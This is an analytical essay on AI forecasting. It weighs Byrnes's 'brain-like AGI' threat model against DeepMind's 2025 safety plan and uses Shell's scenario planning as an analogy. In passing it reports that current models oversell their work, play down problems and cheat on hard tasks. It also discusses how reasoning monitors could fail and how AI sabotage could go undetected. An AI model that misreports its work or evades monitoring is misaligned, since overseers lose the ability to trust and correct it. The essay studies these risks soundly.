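*Case study* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023) gives a more specific explanation. Jan Choufoer, who coordinated Shell's refining, had noticed that customers could replace heavy fuel oil with coal or gas but had no substitute for petrol. He proposed building much more capacity for cracking, which turns heavy oil products into lighter ones such as petrol. This was extremely expensive but would pay off well if oil prices jumped. The scenarios supported an idea that Choufoer already had. They could plausibly have made Shell money this way, though *Case study* doesn't report how much Shell earned or what its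 rivals were doing.

Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), both former Shell insiders and one of them from the scenario team, are more sceptical. They interviewed almost all the surviving veterans of Shell's scenario planning for a history of it. In *Living in the Futures*, they report no solid examples of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies, and refer to the "mythology" around the 1970s oil crises. They also cite the historian Keetie Sluyterman's milder view that Shell was perhaps quicker than others to notice changes. Their failure to find a clear success deserves considerable weight, because they value scenario planning and would have had every reason to publicise one.

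*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces much of the legend to business journalists and editors of the late 1980s and 1990s, who presented Wack as a visionary with mystical training. Fosbrook calls the link between the scenarios and Shell's financial success questionable, and notes that insiders assembled the only public archive. Turnbull welcomes this correction but concludes from Wack's papers that the forecasts did influence the company. Both can be right, because a forecast may change a company's decisions without making them more profitable than a competitor's.

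The historian Jenny Andersson doubts that foresight was the main purpose of Shell's scenarios. In *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), she argues that Shell used them to shape expectations at a time when oil-producing countries and environmentalists were both describing oil as a limited resource. In successive rounds of scenarios, Shell's planners contrasted an attractive world of open markets with a disorderly one of state control, and they presented this contrast to governments as well as to their own managers.

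Wack's article partly supports this, since he says his team wrote the B family to destroy the assumptions managers were relying on. The three-miracles scenario was thus written to persuade. Sceptical managers could still check its reserve estimates and production figures, whereas the four scenarios of 1971 had given them nothing to check.

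## The view that threat models wrongly assume today's training methods will last

Wack could point to known quantities, such as Iran's shrinking reserves, to show that the old oil trend had to end. The best-known critic of the assumption that today's AI training methods will last is Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works largely from neuroscience. He makes a different kind of argument in two posts from June 2025. In the first, *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that a far more powerful kind of learning must be possible because human brains already use it. "Foom" is slang for a sudden leap to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

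Byrnes accuses alignment researchers of inconsistency. He says they readily agree that training methods might change before superintelligence, but if you ask them anything else about the future of AI, "they'll answer as if they expect no such change". He estimates, without a survey, that probably more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. In support, he names organisations and says he once scrolled through 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, a research site, before finding one that neither concerned today's language models nor assumed they would scale up. That is weak evidence of what people believe, since a researcher may study language models simply because they are the most capable systems available.

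Some of the people Byrnes criticises reject the charge. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose had argued that AI is easy to control because developers can directly adjust a network's internal numbers. Byrnes objected that this would not carry over to an AI unlike a language model. Belrose denied this in a reply to his post *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose*, saying the argument covers almost any system that developers align by this kind of direct optimisation.

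Byrnes says he believes that language models will fall short of superintelligence, but that he won't argue for it. By June 2026 he regretted writing of a "plateau", and compared language models to chess engines, which keep getting better at chess and will never take over the world. So his case lacks the kind of predetermined element that Shell's planners had. He aims to show what could replace the trend and how badly prepared people would be.

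### The brain as proof that another method exists

The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random. Even if that is wrong, he argues, the design of the whole brain fits into a fairly small genome and has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People with brains of that design invented farming, science and rockets without outside help. A person can start practising with an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot and improve within hours, without a research project first.

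Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He calls an AI built on this core "brain-like AGI". It would still be a form of machine learning, but closer to MuZero than to a chatbot. MuZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned games by planning and trial and error.

Critics dispute how different the brain is. People often point out that a teenager learns to drive in about 30 hours, while a self-driving car needs vastly more data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) answers that the teenager is only fine-tuning after two decades of pretraining. Byrnes agreed that the comparison was unfair and said he had only meant to show that AGI does not exist yet. A commenter on his 2025 post quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter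 added that several rivals to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, match its performance without substantially beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. But the similar performance also fits Byrnes's view, because the limit could lie in the approach that all these designs share.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* asks how new a new paradigm would have to be, and treats the history of AI as a family tree running from 1950s neural networks to the transformer in 2017 and trained reasoning in 2024. AGI would very likely still use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. A method that branched off in 2017 would share much more with current models than one that branched off in 1967, so more of today's safety research might still apply to it. The brain shows that a better learning algorithm exists, but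 not how much it differs from current ones or when anyone will find it. Byrnes's tentative guess is 5 to 25 years.

### From a toy model to superintelligence

Byrnes thinks the new method could reach human level from scratch with a thousandth of the computation developers used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the new method would need about 2 × 10²². A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. At that rate, the training run would cost about $13,000.

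He also guesses that once the new method does anything that looks impressive, superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, or at most two years for a team of 15. He estimates that the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence.

He gives several reasons for such a low figure. Language models became useful early because they copy what people have written. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself, so most of the effort would go into reaching human level at all. Few people will notice a new method until it does something language models can't. By then it would be nearly finished, and its builders could still add neurons, run it faster and let copies share what they learn. If they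 got stuck, they could look for the details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

If this is right, the time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would be two years at most, and a single training run might be enough. The developers would still be testing the system, so they would probably not have released it as a product, and perhaps not even used it much inside the company. Nobody would have had a chance to learn from smaller accidents. Tens of thousands of people around the world would be able to train such a system, so monitoring every giant data centre would help governments only a little. People would deeply regret having relied on gradual release or on rules for large training runs.

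The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that weaker versions would come first. He expects that long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone would use a huge cluster to train an inefficient version that automated big chunks of AI research. Developers would also combine early versions with language models, or train them on human data, to get results sooner. A simple core also does not guarantee quick progress. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet they took many years to develop.

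Greenblatt also drew a different lesson from Go. By his rough estimate, every tenfold increase in computation moved AlphaZero up by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human players. Getting from a skilled human to strongly superhuman play is a climb of about 5.5 standard deviations, so it took perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI that matches top humans more generally, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held for the whole climb, it would take

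10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000

times as much computation. Starting from a $13,000 training run, that comes to about $500 million. A large company could afford this, but a few people in a basement could not, and governments would have a data centre to watch after all.

Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful, the brain may combine, say, 20 innovations, each of which is hard to discover and makes an AI somewhat smarter. Somebody else answered that a person who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answered that a part can help an animal without letting an AI do anything that language models can't. This is possible, but it shows only that a sudden leap could happen and gives little reason to expect one.

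Greenblatt's expectation of a slow climb drew support from the usual account of language model progress, in which efficiency improves several-fold every year. Byrnes disputed that account in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), relying heavily on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed key innovations from small models to see how much each had contributed, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Byrnes attributes most of the rest to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which matter more as models grow.

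He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the roughly 600-fold saving breaks down as

6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600

for cheaper hardware, better learning algorithms, better use of the hardware and better data. Learning algorithms would then have improved only fivefold in seven years. If researchers get close to the limits of a method this quickly, they might do the same with a brain-like one. But Byrnes picked these factors to show that his account was plausible, and he admits to having no experience of training language models. He also doesn't consider the history strong evidence either way. It weakens one reason for expecting a slow climb, while the case for a fast one still rests on his beliefs about the brain.

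The full scenario needs several of these beliefs to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four things has a 50% chance: a brain-like method comes next, it needs very little computation, it needs very little further research, and nobody gets much from combining an early version with language models. Then the scenario's probability is about 6% if the four are independent, and at most 50% if they are not. Greenblatt does not think brain-like AGI is more likely than not, even if something very different replaces language models. So Byrnes has replaced one specific picture of the future with another, which is improbable for the same reason that Kahn and Wiener's was. But even a 6% chance would matter a great deal to someone whose plan had no fallback.

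### Why copying people makes language models milder

*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) explains why Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be much more dangerous than a language model of similar ability. During pretraining, a language model's observations directly shape what it does, because seeing a word in a certain context makes it more likely to produce that word in that context. In humans, by contrast, hearing a sentence improves predictions about sounds, while speaking requires commands to the mouth, and people imitate others only when they want to.

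Byrnes illustrates the difference with a man called Ahmed, who queues for ice cream. An observer without social instincts learns that queueing leads to ice cream, and will queue if they want some. They won't come to feel that queueing is the proper thing to do. Byrnes thinks that a brain-like AGI would see people this way by default, as facts to use in its plans. A language model copies the behaviour itself, and so acquires human habits and desires.

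Byrnes describes later training as changing the proportions of a model's behaviour. In an example with invented numbers, 60% of the behaviour after pretraining is nice and stays nice, 5% is nice only until an opportunity for betrayal arises, and 35% is grumpy or incoherent. Training on human preferences removes the last group but doesn't separate the first two, so they grow to about 92% and 8%. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then rewards success by any means, which favours the second, ruthless group. A brain-like AGI would lack the nice part from the start, because its desires would come from a reward function that programmers wrote. Evolution gave people social instincts, but nobody yet knows how to write the equivalent in code, a problem Byrnes is working on.

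Imitation makes a model human-like, but not necessarily safe. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), Byrnes cites Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which was trained without reinforcement learning and still behaved very badly, though in a recognisably human way.

The same post argues that imitation still accounts for most of what language models can do. As Beren Millidge explains in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), pretraining gives the network a signal for every token, while reinforcement learning often gives only a pass or fail at the end of a long attempt. Byrnes offers a made-up example in which pretraining raises the chance of completing a task from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Measured in bits, where each bit is a doubling of the probability, the contributions are

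log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 and log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10

so pretraining did over 30 times as much.

But bits are a poor measure of importance. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will almost never complete it. If reinforcement learning raises that rate to 95%, the model will complete the task about 36% of the time. One commenter pointed out that a model's goals may take very few bits to describe, and matter far more for safety than the millions of facts it learned in pretraining. Byrnes found this largely reasonable.

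Events since 2025 partly support Byrnes's forecast that more reinforcement learning would make models less nice. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current models often oversell their work, play down problems and cheat, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is roughly the behaviour that training for success by any means would produce. However, GPT-6 Astra received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, so the decline in niceness may not be steady. Byrnes accepts that developers can reduce the damage and that he doesn't know how fast niceness fades.

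In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that imitation will eventually have to give way, either to a new method or to heavily modified language models. In a comment, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position invented language, science and industry, but Byrnes thinks today's language models would fail. They could write textbooks for one another, but they cope badly with large bodies of connected ideas that are far from anything in their training. If they updated their own networks with whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate. They would need to select ideas by whether they worked, and over the centuries this selection would replace what they had learned from people.

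Byrnes comes closest to naming a predetermined element here, because he identifies human examples as something imitation needs and will run out of. A commenter replied that if humans would succeed in the box and language models would not, the models are just imitating humans badly, and better imitation might capture how people learn, along with the social instincts that restrain them. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not the process that changed him, at least not well enough to apply it to an entirely new subject. Developers could test this by giving a model a field missing from its training data and measuring whether it keeps improving.

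### How much current AIs reveal about AGI

Thane Ruthenis reached a more sweeping conclusion in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). Older theories had predicted that AGI would pursue goals single-mindedly. Optimists at the time noted that language models did not, and inferred that the theories were wrong. Ruthenis agreed that language models lack this trait, but argued that if a real AGI must have it, then language models are not on the way to AGI. The older theories could therefore still be right about AGI.

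The argument is valid, but it depends on the premise that AGI must have those traits, and Ruthenis's critics thought he was treating AGI as all or nothing. One of them observed that systems as useful as language models might have been as goal-directed as chimpanzees, which people mostly have to bribe with treats, but they turned out to be much easier to direct. Anyone who had expected dangerous goals at this level of ability should have learned something from that. Another critic suggested that researchers could learn more from careful experiments on deliberately misaligned models than from watching how chatbots behave.

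Ruthenis's position is also hard to test because he can dismiss good behaviour by any current model on the grounds that the model is not an AGI. Bad behaviour is more informative. If language models become more ruthless as they become more capable, they are acquiring the traits he considers essential, and evidence from them should start to count even by his standards. The cheating that Redwood Research describes is a mild example of such behaviour. The claim of "nearly no data" was probably too strong in 2023 and has become harder to defend since.

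### Who would discover the new method

Many researchers who expect a new paradigm think that language models will invent it. In that case, the world would already have AI systems as good as human researchers, and people would have had plenty of warning that something big was happening. Byrnes disagrees, predicting in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models will help only in the way that programming libraries and search engines do. He also says he isn't sure he cares, because he is concerned with what happens after the new method arrives. But whether language models invent the new paradigm matters a lot for preparation. If they do, the threat models that most of the field is working on will have correctly described the years before it arrives, and some of the help assumed in those threat models will exist.

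Byrnes also addressed why nobody has found such a powerful method already, given the money at stake. He conceded that few breakthroughs could have come many years earlier, but listed some that could, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that remained unproven despite a $1 million prize. He wrote that billions of dollars in corporate spending might have produced a proof, but "not necessarily." He added that a proof could be hard to find without being complicated.

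A proof produced with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026. This can be read as evidence against Byrnes's argument. He chose the problem to show that money might not be enough, and it was solved after companies had spent enormous sums, though they spent them on AI in general. An AI that helps settle a question mathematicians had failed to answer for 167 years is also much more than a search engine. It might well help find a new learning algorithm before any small group working alone does.

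The other reading is that the example has worked out as Byrnes intended. He used the hypothesis to show that an answer can exist for a very long time while talented people fail to find it, which is what happened. He never predicted that it would stay unproved. Mathematics also suits language models unusually well, because it has checkable answers and a huge human literature, and in his July 2026 post he expected them to be at their best where both are available. There he also noted that mathematicians could quickly understand earlier AI results in mathematics using ideas they already had. He contrasted this with AlphaZero, which went past centuries of human knowledge of Go in 72 hours. By this standard, the proof would count against him if it rested on a large body of new theory that the AI had built itself.

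Under the second reading, Byrnes's explanation of why nobody has found the method yet still holds. That reading gives less support to his claim that language models won't find it, because AI research also has checkable results. Anyone can train a new algorithm and measure its performance. His best reply would be that a brain-like method does nothing impressive until it is almost complete, so there would be no rising score to guide the search. If Greenblatt is right that weaker versions would already be useful, AI systems could improve them step by step, and other people would have time to notice.

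## The view that current systems are the right basis for planning

Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is built around the current training method and depends on people having time to notice a new one. Shah and colleagues argue that nobody can design useful protections without a basic model of how developers will build AI, and that the current paradigm is the most plausible route to very capable systems. They set out five assumptions, with the evidence for each and the consequences for safety work.

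| Assumption | What it means | Consequence for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Current paradigm continuation | Learning and search, with more computation and data, keep producing the leading systems | Concentrate on supervising and correcting systems that learn |
| No human ceiling | AI doesn't stop improving when it matches the best people | Use AI to help people supervise AI |
| Uncertain timelines | Very capable AI by 2030 is plausible but not certain | Prefer protections that developers could apply at short notice |
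| Potential for accelerating improvement | AI may speed up AI research | Have AI do more of the safety research too |
| Approximate continuity | General capability rises fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort | Test the plan step by step and prepare for the next few increases in scale |

The plan covers AI that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. For writing English, for example, the comparison is with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

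### What counts as the current paradigm

Shah and colleagues' definition is broad. Filan (2025), in *45*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, asked Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on the plan's assumptions, whether giving up transformers would break the first assumption. Albanie said it would not. Evolutionary search, which improves a system by trial and selection, would also fit. Albanie's examples of what would break the assumption were uploaded human brains and systems in which learning was not pivotal, such as the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades.

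By this standard, Byrnes's brain-like AGI would almost certainly belong to the current paradigm. It would learn, and it would plan much as MuZero does. Shah and colleagues cite game-playing programs that combine learning with search as a leading example of the paradigm. The first assumption could therefore hold even if Byrnes were right about everything.

Filan pointed out that a more specific assumption is harder to believe but justifies more of the research that rests on it. Albanie called this one of the looser assumptions in the plan. Yet the plan concentrates on foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks, and on abilities they acquire through gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's numbers. Its main idea for training systems that people can't easily judge is amplified oversight. For example, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws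 in each other's answers, and the developer would then train the model on the judge's verdicts. Albanie conceded that this implicitly assumes something about how developers will train the model.

Shah and colleagues defend a broad assumption, but parts of their plan depend on a narrower one. Evidence that AI will keep relying on learning and search is good evidence for the broad assumption, but it doesn't show that a debate between two copies of a language model would help anyone judge a system that had taught itself concepts no human has.

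### Six claims for continuation

Shah and colleagues consider two ways the first assumption could be false. Progress could nearly stop before AI became dangerous, or another paradigm could replace the current one. They make three claims against each possibility.

Proponents of this view first claim that computation, data and more efficient algorithms have driven progress so far. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. By one estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of language performance halves about every eight months.

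They then claim that these inputs can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for another five years. Here they rely on Sevilla and colleagues (2024), of the research group Epoch AI, who asked whether a company could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. That is 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 took. At fourfold growth a year, the increase would take

log 10,000 / log 4 ≈ 6.6 years

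which, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, ends in late 2029. Sevilla and colleagues looked for anything that might run out first. They checked electricity, chips, training data and the minimum time that each training step takes, and concluded that none of these would stop the trend.

Sevilla and colleagues' inventory is much like the one Wack's team made of the oil-producing countries, except that Sevilla and colleagues found enough of every input for the trend to continue until 2030. A critic who thinks the trend will end sooner can dispute a particular figure. But the inventory covers only inputs, so Shah and colleagues need a third claim, that more inputs will keep producing more capable AI. They support this mainly by pointing out that it has held so far. They would be surprised if it stopped holding, but they allow that it might.

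The other three claims compare the current paradigm with its alternatives. It has a head start in money and expertise. Companies have less reason to fund research into anything else while it keeps producing results. And Shah and colleagues know of no alternative, mature or nascent, that comes close. They acknowledge that cheaper methods become more attractive as training gets more expensive, which counts against the second claim, but they still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research investment.

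These claims are most convincing about a rival method that would need years of heavy investment and visible progress. They are much less convincing about the kind of method Byrnes describes, which a small team could train cheaply and which would do nothing impressive until it was nearly finished. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of known rivals doesn't rule one out, since science has had many paradigm shifts.

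### Protections at short notice, and risks to leave for later

The plan is meant to be "anytime", meaning a company could put it into practice whenever it became necessary, because preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early. If very capable AI arrives by 2030 and the company has spent the years until then on theory that needs another decade, it has nothing to use. If AI takes longer, the company can revise its plan. Shah and colleagues therefore concentrate on methods that fit into present-day development and leave out slower research, such as mathematical theories of agents or formal proofs that a system is safe. They consider this research worth funding. But a company that always preferred the quick methods would never have the slow ones ready, because research that takes ten years has to start ten years before anyone needs it.

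Shah and colleagues also leave some dangers for later. They prepare for abilities they can already foresee and wait for more evidence before preparing for others. This is their response to what they call an evidence dilemma, in which precautions against a distant risk may turn out to be useless or even harmful, but a company can't wait for proof when the harm could be severe.

Goal drift is one of the risks that Shah and colleagues postpone. A system that learned a great deal while running might revise its basic concepts, and its goals might change with them. Nothing it had learned about safety in training would then be reliable. In 2025 they thought that models were far too weak at this kind of learning for that to happen. Transformers also give up the capacity for long chains of internal reasoning in exchange for fast, parallel training, so the danger might not arise "without significant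 architectural innovation".

But Shah and colleagues' definition of the paradigm allows for new architectures. Their decision to postpone addressing goal drift therefore relies on a more specific kind of continuity than the one they argue for. It also postpones addressing much of what worries Byrnes, whose sealed-box thought experiment is about systems that keep forming new ideas long after they have used up what people taught them. Shah and colleagues do recommend monitoring how well models learn new skills, so that developers would notice if the risk became more plausible.

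They also leave superintelligence for later, because it would have abilities that nobody has yet considered. They hope to reach it by bootstrapping, in which aligned AI systems help align their more capable successors. This requires systems that really try to do the job well. Restrictions that stop a hostile AI from causing a disaster wouldn't make it do good research, and any sabotage might be hard to detect.

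### Which jumps the plan can absorb

The plan depends on progress being approximately continuous, because postponing a risk makes sense only if there will be some warning of it. Shah and colleagues cite evidence from benchmarks and the history of technology that large jumps are rare. The plan still allows for sudden improvements within three limits.

Planning from current systems requires that jumps in capability not be too large, too frequent or too general. A model shouldn't go from completely unable to do a task to reliably able in a single step, because the harms of concern involve complicated plans, which require reliability. A company can mount an emergency effort after an occasional surprise, but not every month. If a model suddenly improves at only one thing, its weaknesses elsewhere will probably still prevent it from carrying out a real task.

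Generality matters so much because a harmful plan can require many different skills. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each needing a different skill, and the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. It completes the plan about once in a thousand attempts. Raising its chance to 99% at one step only doubles that rate, to about two in a thousand. If its chance rises to 99% at all ten steps, it completes the plan about 90% of the time.

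The same calculation also shows a weakness in the third limit. Suppose the model is already at 99% on nine of the steps and at 5% on the last. It completes the plan less than 5% of the time, but if that one skill also jumps to 99%, it completes the plan about 90% of the time. A narrow jump is harmless only while the model has other weaknesses, and models have fewer of them as they improve. A company that keeps to the three limits would need to track what its model still can't do, as well as how suddenly each ability arrives.

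Filan pointed out that progress can be continuous relative to inputs and still be very fast in calendar time. If AI speeds up AI research, the next stage might arrive in three days and the one after that in a day and a half, which is too fast for people to run an experiment, think about the result and design a new protection. Albanie agreed that AI systems would have to do much of the safety work at that speed. Developers would keep checking how much further progress their existing protections could handle, and they would have to stop if they could no longer make a convincing case for continuing. The plan therefore relies on a company being willing to stop when its research is going fastest.

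### What follows if an assumption is wrong

Shah and colleagues think that being wrong would do little harm if AI progress stalled, because most of the danger would recede too. After a change of paradigm, however, they "will need to fundamentally reconsider" the approach. Their case for continuity might also fail then, since they accept that their historical evidence on jumps may not apply after a large enough change. They don't develop this point because they would have to reconsider the approach anyway.

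Shah and colleagues are unusually candid about their main assumption, but that doesn't give them a second plan if it is wrong. Albanie told Filan that the company would very probably replan within five years anyway, which is a reasonable answer if a new paradigm takes several years to mature in public. If Byrnes is right that the last stage would take two years at most and attract little attention, the company might not realize it needed a new plan until it was too late to make one.

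### The researchers who doubted that scaling would be enough

Many AI researchers did not share Shah and colleagues' confidence. In a survey published with a March 2025 report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a US-based scientific society, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely that "scaling up current approaches" would produce AGI. Fortune (2025) presented this as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models).

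The survey had 475 respondents, of whom two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth of all respondents were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body, so the figure for each topic comes from people who were interested enough to pick it. Academics may be less inclined than company researchers to believe in a method they can't afford to use, but they also have no product to promote.

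The 76% also disagree with Shah and colleagues less than it seems. Someone can believe that scaling up today's methods won't produce AGI and still expect better learning and search algorithms to produce it. Shah and colleagues would count that as a continuation of the current paradigm.

AI has kept improving since the survey, which is evidence against reading it as a sign that progress was about to stall. By July 2026 the best model could fix nearly all the software bugs in a test where the top score had been about half in late 2024, and companies were still making their leading models by pretraining and reinforcement learning. AAAI also reports that 61.8% of respondents thought symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. That view looks weaker now, because most of the improvement in reasoning has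 come from models that learn, although symbolic tools do help, for example when a program checks a model's answers during training.

The doubters can fairly reply that companies did more than scale up. They also added long training on problems with checkable answers, new mixtures of data, and tools. The survey question also had no deadline, and people who reserve the term AGI for a system that learns new subjects as flexibly as a person can still answer no. The past two years have shown that the current paradigm could improve much more than many researchers expected, but not that it can reach AGI.

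### How soon a new paradigm might come

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI isn't necessarily far off even if the 76% are right that it requires a new paradigm. He disagrees with the many people who conclude that it must be, and uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law to estimate how long a new paradigm might take.

The rule treats the present as a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. There is then a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of the gap. If so, at least three quarters of it has already passed, and the time left is no more than a third of the time gone. More generally, if the last breakthrough came a years ago, the chance of another within t years is

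P = t / (t + a)

The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is

3 / (3 + 9) = 25%

and it reaches 50% after nine years. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the 25% point comes after about five years and the 50% point after 16. Three to five years is roughly how long people who expect language models to become AGI think it will take. So even a firm believer in a new paradigm should, on this argument, allow a substantial chance of AGI on much the same schedule.

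The formula also gives a 25% chance that we are in the first quarter of the gap, in which case the next advance comparable to the transformer is more than 27 years away and the next one comparable to deep learning is more than 48. Alexander is arguing only that nobody can safely dismiss the risk, so a chance of a short wait is enough. The formula alone doesn't show that a new paradigm is coming soon. To support that claim, Alexander adds that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and that AI systems will soon add to it, so the formula probably overestimates the wait.

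The answer also depends heavily on which past discovery the next one has to match. Alexander's own list of landmarks gives these results for 2026:

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reasoning (2024) | 2 | 60% | 83% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 38% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 5% | 14% |

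If the paradigm is the transformer, which was eight years old in 2025, the rule gives a 5/13, or 38%, chance of an equally large advance within the plan's five-year horizon. If the paradigm is learning in neural networks, which goes back about 70 years, the chance is 5/75, or about 7%. Filan similarly reasoned that a paradigm that has survived 12 years has roughly a one in 12 chance of ending each year, which comes to about 35% over five years. These figures are much too crude to use as forecasts, but they show how much the definition of the paradigm matters to DeepMind's plan. The broad assumption looks fairly safe by this method, but it seems a company should have a fallback for the narrower one, which parts of the plan need.

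### Whether a new paradigm would start where language models stop

Alexander also argues that a new paradigm might hardly show up in the overall trend. In the past, when a method stopped improving with more computation, new methods let scaling continue. While language models keep improving, the big companies have no reason to risk a switch. If the models stall, Alexander expects companies to spend a few months trying existing proposals until one works and progress resumes from where it left off. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that delay to scaling up, and companies now already have the computers. He concludes that extending the language-model trend is the best way to forecast AI, even for people who think language models will fail.

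Alexander's argument partly conflicts with DeepMind's. Shah and colleagues count existing investment as an obstacle to any new paradigm, because companies built their equipment for the current one and a new one couldn't use it as efficiently. Alexander expects the same computers to speed up a new paradigm. Both could be right about different methods, because a new method could use most of the equipment if it still trained large neural networks, but much less if it didn't.

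The history of image recognition fits Alexander's account fairly well. Shah and colleagues recount that transformers beat the older convolutional networks only when researchers trained them on far more than the million images in the standard dataset. Finding this out took a lot of data and computation. But the case also shows that two methods can improve at different rates. Shah and colleagues expect a radically different training technique to follow its own scaling law, meaning its own relation between computation and performance. Alexander gives no reason why the new law should have the same slope as the old one. The claim that companies will wait for a stall before switching also leaves out small groups and academics, who have no language-model business to protect.

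### What a correct forecast of capability leaves out

Alexander's argument supports using current systems to forecast what AI will be able to do, but not what it will try to do or how easily people could inspect it. Suppose he is completely right. Language models stall in 2029, a company switches to a method that learns continually from its own experience, and progress in general capability pauses only briefly. Capability forecasts based on language models would hold up. But if the new system doesn't reason in text, the safety team's monitors, which read visible reasoning, would no longer work. The team would also have tested honesty only on models that had learned from human writing, and nobody would know whether the new system had similar motives.

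Rohin Shah draws a similar distinction even within the current paradigm. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025, speaking for himself and not for Google, he said he thought an unexpected leap in capability from one model to the next was unlikely. But he thought a tendency to behave badly could change "pretty significantly between models", because it depends on details of the training after pretraining, where small changes can have big effects.

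This difference affects how a company should test its models. Shah, one of the main defenders of planning from current systems, would judge a new model's dangerous abilities from tests of its predecessor, as long as the company sets its alarm thresholds low enough to leave a margin. But Shah doesn't extrapolate motives in this way, and thinks the company has to test the new model itself before release if the case for its safety depends on its good behaviour.

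Shah's case for visible reasoning is also narrower than the case for the paradigm. Information in an ordinary transformer passes up through the layers once and can return to the bottom only as text, so the network can do only a limited number of steps internally and has to write down some of its reasoning on hard problems. Companies have a strong economic reason to keep this design, because it lets their chips do a huge number of calculations in parallel during pretraining. Shah's median guess was that monitoring visible reasoning would remain useful for another four or five years, but he told Wiblin that the argument covers transformers and "not necessarily other architectures". Nine months later OpenAI released Astra. Even if Astra's loops add little depth, as OpenAI maintains, this kind of change could undo Shah's argument without ending the paradigm.

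### What DeepMind has changed since 2025

The 2025 plan was still in place more than a year later. In their team's update, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) call it the best place to read their overall vision. They don't withdraw any of the five assumptions, and in one respect they now rely more heavily on current systems. The team used to avoid working on the alignment of Gemini, Google's main model, partly because present-day problems "seemed poor analogies for future risks". By July 2026 they thought alignment progress on current models had a good chance of carrying over to the models that will substantially speed up AI research, because the two were probably similar enough.

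This update can be reconciled with what Shah had told Wiblin seven months earlier, that success in aligning current models was not much evidence about the problems that had worried Shah in the first place. Those problems concern systems whose reasoning people can no longer follow, while the update concerns the models that come just before them. The bet that future models will resemble current ones therefore only has to hold for these nearer models. Beyond that, the plan depends on bootstrapping, in which the nearer models, if they turn out well, help with the later ones.

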